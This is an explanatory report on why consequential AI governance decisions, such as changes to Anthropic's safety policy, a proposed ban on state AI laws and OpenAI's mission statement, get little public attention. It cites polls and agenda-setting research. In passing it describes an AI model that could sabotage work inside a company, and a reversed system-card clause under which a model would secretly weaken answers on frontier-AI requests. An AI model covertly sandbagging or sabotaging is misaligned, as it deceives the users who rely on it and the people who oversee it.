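# Why some high-stakes AI governance events draw little public attention

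## What does it mean for an AI governance event to go unnoticed?

AI governance is the laws, standards, institutions and company commitments that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some decisions that change it make headlines for weeks, but many others get almost no attention. On May 14, 2025, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, amended a footnote in its safety policy so that an important security standard no longer covered theft by certain insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its public log of such changes. Eight days later, the company announced that it was applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

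### Events, and who makes them

An AI governance event is a decision by a government, company or standards body that changes the rules, institutions or commitments controlling how people build or use AI. A legislature may pass a law or add an AI amendment to a bill on another subject. A president or governor may issue an executive order or appoint an agency head. A standards committee may publish a technical standard, which lawmakers and buyers may later treat as the definition of good practice. A company may revise its own policy.

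A duty may also lapse because the law behind it had an end date and nobody renewed it. This still counts as a governance event, even though nobody has to sign anything, because somebody had the power to extend the duty and did not. It is probably the hardest kind to notice, since no new document has to appear when the duty ends. Speeches, product launches and accidents are not governance events, though they may lead to one.

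A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its safety framework is a published document that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the steps the company will take if it finds them.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have a frontier AI safety policy. The companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and some governments have since made them a legal requirement. California's Senate Bill 53, dated September 29, 2025 in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

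Anthropic still writes the policy, though, and can change it. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside trust. The company also promises to post the new text before it takes effect and to log the differences. So anyone could have read the May 2025 footnote.

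### Coverage, awareness, concern and salience

"Public attention" can mean several different things, and a decision can have one of them without the others.

News coverage is how much the media report on something, and researchers usually measure it by counting articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used 40 AI-related keywords to search GDELT, a database of online news, for articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The search returned 921,057 links. Removing press-release sites and other sources that were not on a curated list of news outlets left 178,172, and only 31,252 of those had retrievable text, because the rest were behind paywalls or no longer online. Even a very large count is therefore incomplete, and it shows what outlets published, not what people read. A total for "AI" can also rise steeply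 while no reporter covers a given governance decision, and a decision without a name, such as a change to a footnote, is hard to search for.

Awareness means knowing that something happened. Pollsters measure it by asking "How much have you heard or read about this?", with answers from "a lot" to "nothing at all". Some people say they have heard of things they haven't, so a low figure is more trustworthy than a high one.

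Concern is whether people worry about something, and pollsters measure it with questions such as "How concerned are you about AI?" Because the interviewer brings up the topic, a person who goes months without thinking about AI can still sincerely answer "very concerned".

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues, not what they think about it. The standard measure is an open-ended question. Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts their answers into groups. In February 2026, 29% named some aspect of government or politics and 20% named immigration. Immigration had been at 19% in December and 10% in January, so a single month's result is weak evidence of lasting salience.

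People can worry about AI and still put many other issues ahead of it, so high concern doesn't imply high salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but in its own five-country survey of June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Open-ended questions may also hide some of the worry, since a person who fears losing work to AI may simply answer "jobs".

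An AI governance event goes unnoticed when news outlets give it little or no coverage and few people outside the field know that it happened. Concern about AI in general may still be high. This definition uses coverage and awareness because both can apply to a single event. Salience nearly always applies to a whole issue, since people answer Gallup's question about the country's most important problem by naming issues rather than events.

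### Three agendas, and which way influence runs

Political scientists call a ranked list of issues an agenda. The media agenda is what the news covers, the public agenda is what people think is important, and the policy agenda is what officials are working on. Most research on how the three connect goes back to *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw's 1972 study of one American town during the 1968 presidential campaign.

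Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw drew names at random from the lists of registered voters in five precincts of Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They interviewed 100 people who had not firmly decided how to vote, because they expected these voters to be the most open to campaign news. Each person named the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, "regardless of what politicians say". Over the same weeks, the researchers collected news from the five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. They sorted the news and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories, and separated major stories from minor ones by length and position.

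The emphasis that major stories gave to the main issues correlated almost perfectly with the emphasis that voters gave them, at +.967, where +1 is a perfect correlation. For minor stories the correlation was +.979.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The study covers only five main issues. Of all major stories, 10% dealt with foreign policy, 6% with law and order, and 2% each with fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights. With so few points, much of a high correlation can come from voters putting Vietnam and crime ahead of the rest. The figures also describe voters as a group, since McCombs and Shaw did not match each person's list to what that person had read or watched. In a later overview, McCombs reports that most comparisons of this kind yield +.50 or better, which is probably a fairer estimate of the link's strength.

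The larger difficulty is that the correlation doesn't show what caused it. News coverage may have shaped what voters thought was important, editors may have guessed what voters cared about and printed that, or both may have been reacting to the same war and the same crime. McCombs and Shaw admit that their correlations do not prove agenda-setting, but they argue that the other explanations are less plausible. They reason that few voters ever see a campaign in person, so most of what they know must come from the media, directly or through other people. And journalists and audiences usually differ over what is newsworthy, so editors following their readers would be unlikely to produce a near-perfect match.

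People notice rising prices from their own experience, but hardly anyone outside a company would learn of a change to its security standard unless somebody reported it. The public therefore depends almost completely on the news or specialists to find out about such events.

To find out whether news coverage changes public opinion or follows it, someone has to change the news and see whether opinion changes too. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, did this with residents of New Haven, Connecticut, whom they recruited through classified advertisements and paid $20. Participants filled in a questionnaire, watched what they believed was the previous evening's newscast on each of four days, and filled in a second questionnaire a day after the last broadcast. The researchers had edited the newscasts,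 adding real stories about one national problem from an archive and cutting others to make room, and they randomly assigned each viewing session to one version. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups is very unlikely to come from editors following their audience.

In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories, totaling 18 minutes, about weaknesses in American defense, and 15 saw newscasts with none. Defense rose from sixth to second in a list of eight problems among those who saw the stories, and its position held steady in the other group. The second experiment, with 44 people, tested three problems. Defense rose from sixth to fourth among viewers of defense stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among viewers of pollution stories. Stories about inflation had no effect. The researchers attributed this to inflation's starting average of 18.5 on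 a scale that stopped at 20, which left almost no room to rise. Iyengar and Kinder extended the method in a later book, *News That Matters*.

So news coverage can change the public agenda, at least for a day. But the samples were tiny, the participants were paid volunteers, and Iyengar and colleagues say they do not know how long the effect lasts. Participants also saw between 15 and 21 minutes of coverage of one problem within a week, far more than a single article about an AI policy provides. The experiments support the claim that sustained coverage raises an issue on the public agenda, but they give little reason to think that one story about one decision would.

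The same experiments also showed priming, an effect in which news coverage changes the standards by which people judge their leaders. In the second experiment, viewers' ratings of President Carter's overall performance correlated more strongly with their ratings of his handling of defense if they had watched defense stories (.88) than if they had not (.53). By the same logic, a decision the news ignores is likely to count for little when voters judge whoever made it.

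The effect of public attention on the policy agenda is less clear. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that officials may overlook or put off problems that have little standing with the public, but they did not test this. SB 53 is evidence against it, since California enacted the law about three months after the survey in which people ranked AI so low. Legislators do act on issues that few voters name, but who benefits when they do is a separate question, which bears on whether industry captures its regulators.

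### What makes an event high-stakes

If the measure of an event's importance were the attention it got, no important event could go unnoticed. Any test of importance has to leave attention out. Three questions do most of the work:

- How many people does the decision affect, counting those it would harm if things went wrong?
- How hard is it to reverse?
- Does it remove a check, meaning a duty, an inspection or an approval that lets someone stop or detect a harmful act?

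There is no formula for combining the answers. A strong enough answer to one question can make an event high-stakes, and people who agree on the questions will still disagree about particular events.

The May 2025 footnote amended Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it. Anthropic's policy requires the standard for models including those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a thief released such a model, many people could be at risk. Anthropic can easily reverse the wording, and has issued four further versions of the policy since, but nobody can recall stolen weights. The amendment weakened a check that the company had imposed on itself and took no power away from any outside body.

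The dispute is over how much the change weakened the standard. Anthropic's previous text had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly staff working under the influence of a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic argues that the dangers that trigger the standard do not require protection against either group. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "sophisticated" covered any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which he guessed could be a large share of the technical staff. The change was considerable if he is right, but close to Anthropic's description of it if the group is only a handful of engineers.

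Weakening a safety framework also removes less of a check if the framework never restrained the company much. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which an advocacy group grades AI companies, finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. On this evidence, the footnote is a borderline case. A law that ended a duty to report accidents, for example, would be a much clearer case.

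### When it is enough for specialists to notice

Greenblatt published his objection on May 23, 2025, nine days after the change took effect. He and his readers noticed the event, and for some purposes readers like these are enough. They can find an error, determine what a text commits a company to, and question the people who wrote it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified two passages of its policy after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. Anthropic said neither clarification significantly changed the substance.

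Changing the substance of a policy seems to take more than the attention of specialists. The company did not issue another version of its policy until February 2026, when it rewrote the whole document. Specialists cannot vote an official out of office by themselves, and a forum post does not change what the public names as the country's most important problem. A few hundred informed readers cannot replace a wider public when a decision needs the consent of the people it affects, or when only the fear of losing an election would make an official reconsider.

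Specialists also depend on what the decision-maker chooses to publish. Greenblatt had the exact words of the amendment but could not find out how many employees it covered.

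## How much do people care about AI governance today?

Most Americans have heard a fair amount about AI, and about two-thirds say the government has done too little to regulate it. Yet hardly anybody mentions AI when pollsters ask what the country's most important problem is.

### Awareness and concern

The most detailed record is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Of these, 1,241 people took both surveys.

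In both the spring and the summer, the survey asked people, "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen" about AI. In the spring, 78% said at least a moderate amount, and in the summer, 76% did. In the summer, 91% of people who used AI many times a month or almost daily had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of those who had not used it in the past month. These answers are rough impressions, since the correlation between the same person's answers in the spring and the summer was only .56.

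The institute also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the spring, 65% said "too little", rising to 68% in the summer, while 8% said "too much" both times. In the summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said "too little". In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 91% said that guardrails on AI were important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed progress, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

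It is easy to agree that guardrails are important, and a person can say that the government has done too little without knowing anything it has done. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. Some of that difference may come from how the questionnaire offered the "not sure" answer. Still, a third of the public was unsure about one of the most basic questions in AI governance.

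General concern about AI looks high but fairly flat during 2026. The share of people who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative went from 42% to 39% between the two Annenberg surveys, and that change and the rise in "too little" answers are both small enough to be chance. However, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans in a September poll were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than they had been a year earlier.

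### Salience, and why the figures differ so much

Each month, Gallup telephones about 1,000 adults and asks them an open question about the country's most important problem. The category most likely to include answers about AI is "advancement of computers/technology". In every month from November 2025 to September 2026, 1% or less of respondents gave an answer in it, and in seven of those 11 months less than half a percent did (Gallup 2026; later months from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*). In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% named inflation and 10% named immigration.

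Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but they can't have added much. Unemployment and jobs together never drew more than 3% in those months, so even if everyone who gave either answer had been thinking of AI, the total for AI would have peaked at about 4%.

Other pollsters ask the question differently. For the Pew Research Center report *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) also let people answer in their own words, but asked about the campaign for Congress. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) and a poll by the news outlet Puck (2026) made people choose from a list. In a poll reported by EconoTimes, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, let people count several issues as important.

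| Poll | People asked | How they answered | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, monthly, November 2025 to September 2026 | About 1,000 adults each month | Named the country's most important problem in their own words | 1% or less |
| Daniller and colleagues, July 6–12, 2026 | 2,779 registered voters | Named in their own words the one issue they most wanted candidates to talk about | Under 4% |
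| Navigator Research, May 5–14, 2026 | 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts | Chose the top priority for Congress from a list, then a second | 1% as first choice, 2% as first or second |
| Puck, July 2026 | Voters | Chose the country's most important issue from a list of 16, then a second | 2% as first choice, 4% as first or second |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12, 2026 | 1,119 adults | Could count several issues among the most important to their vote | 35% |

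The share of people who pick AI as an important issue ranges from under 1% to 35% across polls, and the form of the question probably explains most of that range. Reminding people of AI by listing it does little by itself, since voters who saw it on the Navigator and Puck lists still hardly ever chose it. The share rises much more when people can pick many issues without giving any up. Puck's figure doubled when voters had a second choice. In the AP-NORC poll, 85% counted the economy as important, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. Those shares add up to 337%, so the average person counted more than three of the five.

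This comparison is rough, because the polls reached different people in different months, and AI may have gained some ground by October. Gallup's own figures for health care are a better check. In September, 3% of adults named it as the country's most important problem. In October, Gallup had registered voters rate a list of issues, and health care was near the top (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), with 50% calling it "extremely important" (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*). The questions differ, but hardly anyone's view of health care can have changed that much in a month.

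Every issue outside the top few also gets a low percentage when the question is open-ended. Education drew 1% in Gallup's September poll, the same as technology, yet 62% of voters told Pew that education was important to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). So the 1% for technology doesn't mean that people think AI is trivial. Questions that ask people to rate each issue are more useful for comparing issues below the top few, and AI does badly on those too, at 29 points behind the Iran war in the AP-NORC poll.

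Congressional staff also seem to think AI is a low priority for voters. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, surveyed senior staff members for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* and asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the rising cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centers. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI, at 7% and 5%. If officials put off problems that they think voters don't care about, as Iyengar and colleagues suggested, then what staff believe about voters matters as much as what voters think. These staff members had little reason to tell their bosses that a vote on AI would decide an election.

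### An issue that neither party owns

Voters who care about AI also have trouble turning that concern into a vote. In July 2026, Daniller and colleagues asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on 12 policy areas. On AI, 23% agreed with the Republicans, 22% with the Democrats and 51% with neither. The next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. Of the roughly 1,270 adults asked about AI, 49% chose "neither", again the highest figure for any issue, ahead of 41% on reducing corruption.

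The polls don't show whether these people reject the parties' positions on AI or don't know what they are. On most issues, voters can rely on party labels instead of following particular bills. Half the public can't do that on AI, so they would have to learn about individual decisions to reward or punish anyone for them.

Party loyalty still affects how people answer questions about AI regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a question on whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done better or worse than Donald Trump on eight issues. AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers, 24%, and the center describes the issue as relatively unpolarized. But 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have done better on it, a gap of 65 points that is still large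 despite being the smallest of the eight. When a question names politicians, most people seem to answer as partisans, even if they have no clear idea of the parties' policies on the subject.

### The exception: data centers

Data centers house the computers that train and run AI models, and they use a great deal of electricity. Annenberg asked people in the spring and again in the summer whether they would support or oppose building new data centers in their area. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. Views shifted by about the same amount among people who answered both surveys as in the whole sample, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the rise in opposition. Opposition rose more among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, than among Democrats, who were more opposed in the spring.

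Quinnipiac's September poll found even more opposition, with 72% against building an AI data center in their community and 21% in favor. Opposition may be lower in Annenberg's poll partly because Annenberg let people answer "neither", which 25% did in the summer.

There is some evidence that data centers matter to voters, though opposition to them could be as weak a guide to votes as the demand for guardrails. In Gallup's October 1–19 poll of registered voters, 30% rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Officials also risk losing support by backing data centers. Kiley and colleagues, whose October report draws on 3,917 registered voters, found that 61% dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. Even among Republican voters, 44% dislike such officials and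 14% like them.

Data centers are only a partial exception. In Gallup's open-ended question for September, technology and the environment each drew 1%, and energy drew less than half a percent. So few voters bring up data centers themselves, though many will weigh the issue once somebody raises it.

Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac, says "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address." Neighbors can see a construction site without reading the news, and they expect to live with its downsides themselves. A change to a company's safety framework has no location, and any harm from it would be spread over many people and might never happen. If Triantoro is right, the public will notice AI decisions with visible, nearby downsides and overlook most others, however important they are.

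A rival explanation is that people dislike any huge building near their homes, in which case the polls reveal little about AI. Annenberg's spring survey offers some evidence that costs matter, since 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14% expected a positive one. But 26% were unsure, so fear of higher bills is probably not the whole reason. A pollster could separate the two explanations by asking the same people about a warehouse of the same size.

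Abortion is a useful comparison because a government decision there did affect people directly. Each December, AP-NORC asks Americans to list up to five problems they want the government to work on. According to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 2% named abortion or women's rights in 2020. The Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and the share was 16% in December 2024 before falling to 4% a year later. The 2024 election campaign probably accounts for some of the peak. Still, the low figures for AI describe 2025 and 2026, and a decision that people felt in their own lives could change them quickly.

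### Other countries

Comparable figures from outside the United States are scarcer and older. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Economic problems came first overall, and 23% of adults in the median country named them, according to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026). Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the United States was unusual in putting politics first, as only eight other countries did.

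This fits the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which AI ranked low. But both studies predate 2026, so they can't show whether people in other countries share Americans' anger about data centers.

### The question pollsters rarely ask

All of these figures are about AI in general, and polls on AI rarely ask about specific governance events. Annenberg's questionnaires cover what people have heard about AI, how often they use it, what effects they expect, regulation, data centers and their own jobs, but no question names a particular law, executive order or company policy.

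Pollsters do ask how much people have seen or heard about other subjects. In the same May 2026 survey that put AI at 1%, Navigator asked about businesses getting money back after the Supreme Court overturned certain tariffs. Only 10% had heard "a lot" and 34% "some", while 24% had heard nothing. More people had heard about the law ending taxes on tips and overtime, with 29% saying "a lot" and 40% "some". This may be because the tax law changes what many workers take home, whereas the refunds go to companies.

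Those two results give a rough idea of what to expect for AI. The respondents were likely voters in closely contested districts, who probably follow politics more than most people do, yet a quarter of them had heard nothing about refunds that followed a Supreme Court ruling. Presumably far fewer people would have heard of an amendment to a company's safety policy, but that is a guess until someone polls on it. A good survey would also ask about a made-up decision, to see how many people claim to have heard of it. Until pollsters ask such questions, the best evidence of whether people noticed an AI decision is how much news coverage it got.

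## Which AI governance events were noticed, and which were not?

Anthropic changed the same safety policy in May 2025 and again in February 2026, and Congress dealt with the same AI provision twice within six weeks. In each pair, one event drew far more attention than the other. Comparing these events is more useful than comparing unrelated cases because the subject and many of the decision-makers stay the same.

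Each case below has a rough count of the large outlets (news organizations with a national or international readership) that covered it within a week. The counts are minimums, and they leave out republished copies, which would exaggerate the coverage. For example, KRDO, a Colorado television station, carried CNN's article on Anthropic's 2026 policy, and the two count as one story.

### A footnote and a rewrite

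Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard covers, and explained why in a changelog on the last page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It gave a different reason for each of the two kinds of dangerous model that trigger the standard.

The first kind of model could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using such a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. The second kind of model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The company said the main danger from this kind was that the AI system would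 sabotage work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing it.

Both arguments are weaker if a stolen model spreads. A thief who leaked the weights would give many people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. A rival developer could also use a stolen model that can do AI research to speed up its own work. Greenblatt raised similar objections in his forum post. When Anthropic launched the new protections, it said it would keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats".

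No large outlet seems to have covered the footnote within a week, and Greenblatt's post seems to be the first public criticism. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* covered the same policy at about the same time, just after the release of Claude Opus 4, but it was mainly about a different promise. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define its ASL-4 safety level before it reached ASL-3.

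The company recorded in its changelog for version 2.1, dated March 31, 2025, about seven weeks before the article, that it had dropped the general form of that promise. It explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete clarified after publication that Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it. Even a reporter checking the company's promises could easily have missed that discussion.

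The February 2026 rewrite was much more visible, with coverage from at least five large outlets, most of them within two days. Anthropic published version 3.0 on Tuesday, February 24, with a long blog post explaining its reasons, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, gave an interview to TIME. CNN covered the change in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco), and Semafor and Fortune (2026) had stories by Wednesday. The Wall Street Journal ran "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments".

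The stories were mainly about the pause. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop work if its safety measures fell behind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the new version removes this language. The new version also moves some security measures, including protection against theft by governments, into a list of "industry-wide recommendations" that Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. The company kept all the protections it already had in place.

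Anthropic's central reason was competition. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave further reasons in its blog post:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
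- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest of its five levels of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably, because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. That seems right, since a competitor's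 behavior doesn't prevent a company from hiring safety staff.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi is harsher and accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. But he prefers an open announcement to a silent policy change just before a release, which is close to what critics accused the company of in May 2025.

### What the coverage left out

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment made headlines in February 2026, but Williams and Freund trace the commitment's escape clause back to 2023. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. That change made the commitment much easier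 to escape 16 months before the news of its removal. According to Williams and Freund, many people still seem to have thought it was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

The rewrite also contained changes that got less attention. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, Anthropic had to develop an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in its log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the promise of an affirmative case and raised the threshold to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

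In exchange, the company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. They cover all its public models and some internal ones, and may contain part of the same analysis. But news coverage often addresses only part of an event, and the CNN article covered the pause, the company's new safety goals and its dispute with the Pentagon without mentioning the threshold.

Anthropic has not restored the pause commitment, but in its current policy it still promises to delay in two situations. The first is if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are not as good.

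On April 29, 2026, Anthropic also changed the policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside trust that the board consults, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund had complained in March that the policy required such reviews only under narrow conditions. The change went in the direction they wanted, though there is no evidence that their criticism caused it.

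On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This pause is narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. Anthropic can therefore still choose to pause, but it is rarely required to.

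Version 3.0 again addresses the insiders that the 2025 footnote excluded. For models above the new research threshold, its industry-wide recommendations include security strong enough that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could do little to cause a catastrophe. This standard is stricter than the one Anthropic weakened in 2025, but the company only recommends it.

In both events, Anthropic changed the same document, and its board had to approve the change. But the rewrite was a much bigger change than the footnote, Anthropic gave interviews about it, and it came in the same week that the Defense Secretary threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract. A source told CNN that the policy change had nothing to do with that dispute, but Fortune covered the two together. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap in coverage, so the comparison can't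 isolate a single cause.

### One provision, two votes

The second pair is a better match because both events concern the same proposal. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill of more than 1,000 pages, by 215 votes to 214. One short section would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing most laws aimed at AI.

This was a high-stakes event by any of the tests that don't count public attention. It affected everyone in the country, and it removed a check, since states were passing AI laws and Congress had not passed a general one. Under the ban, California could not have enforced SB 53, which it enacted four months later. A later Congress could have repealed the ban, but only by passing another law.

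Some news outlets covered the ban before the House voted, although people often say that nobody noticed the section. The technology outlet 404 Media reported the ban on May 12, soon after a House committee published the text. The Associated Press covered it on May 16, the same week that 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, and CNN followed on May 19.

Yet Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote on June 3 that she had not known about the section and would have voted against the bill if she had. Politicians who regret a vote have a reason to claim ignorance, so her account deserves some caution, but she could plausibly have missed two pages in a bill of that length. The section had received coverage, but it apparently did not reach her. The bill passed by one vote, so hers could have defeated it that day, although the House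 leadership might have cut the section or won over someone else.

The Senate then changed the proposal several times. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, tied it to federal broadband money, so that states would have to suspend their AI laws to receive some of the funds. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed with Cruz on a shorter, five-year ban, then withdrew her support the next day. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the section, and the bill became law without it. At least five large outlets covered the vote, including Reuters, the Associated Press and TIME.

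Opposition was less complete than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, Cruz and other senators who had been willing to accept some version of the ban voted to remove it. By then the vote was a way to drop a proposal that had become a problem for the larger bill.

Attention grew between May and July, but so did organized opposition from governors, attorneys general and advocacy groups, many of whom had known about the section before most of the public did. The voting rules also differed. House members could vote only for or against the whole bill, including its tax cuts, so a member who knew all about the ban might still have voted for the bill. The Senate's budget rules let any senator force a vote on an amendment, so Blackburn could make her colleagues take a position on this section alone. The outcome changed as attention rose, but because of these other differences,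 the two votes don't show that attention caused the change.

The effort to block state AI laws continued after the removal. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. Court challenges are a weaker tool than a ban because a judge has to agree, but they serve the same aim, and the order needed no vote in Congress.

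### A word in a tax form

American nonprofits file a public tax form each year that includes a short mission statement. OpenAI's form for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, which became public in November 2025, omitted "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gave the mission as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

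Large outlets do not seem to have reported the change at the time. It became widely known only in February 2026, after Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, wrote about it in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The public document went unreported for about three months, far longer than Anthropic's footnote did.

It is unclear how much the change matters. The new wording closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, so the company could reasonably say that it was matching the tax form to its better-known statement. The form also does little to restrain the company. The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 have more force and include safety duties. However, OpenAI was becoming a more conventional for-profit company in the same period, which is when a promise to put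 humanity ahead of financial return would matter most. The deleted phrase about money may be more important than the deleted word "safely", which the headlines were about.

This case shows that the attention an event eventually gets is a poor measure of its importance. A missing word is easy to report and understand. The broader escape clause in Anthropic's 2024 policy probably did more to change what a company had to do, but explaining it to a newspaper reader would take several paragraphs.

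### A clause reversed within days

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. According to one clause in the card, the model would recognize requests related to building the most advanced language models and make its answers to them less useful without telling the user.

A researcher who got a bad answer could therefore have mistaken deliberately weakened help for the best the model could do. Like the footnote and the mission statement, the clause was in a published document, but this time readers objected within days. By June 11, the company had apologized and dropped the secrecy, Maxwell Zeff reported in WIRED. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes "a huge outcry" before the reversal. WIRED is the only large outlet that clearly covered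 it that week, so a company can reverse a decision quickly without much general news coverage.

Anthropic explained that it had wanted to release the model both quickly and safely. Users can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and wrongly flag very few requests. It then called this "the wrong tradeoff".

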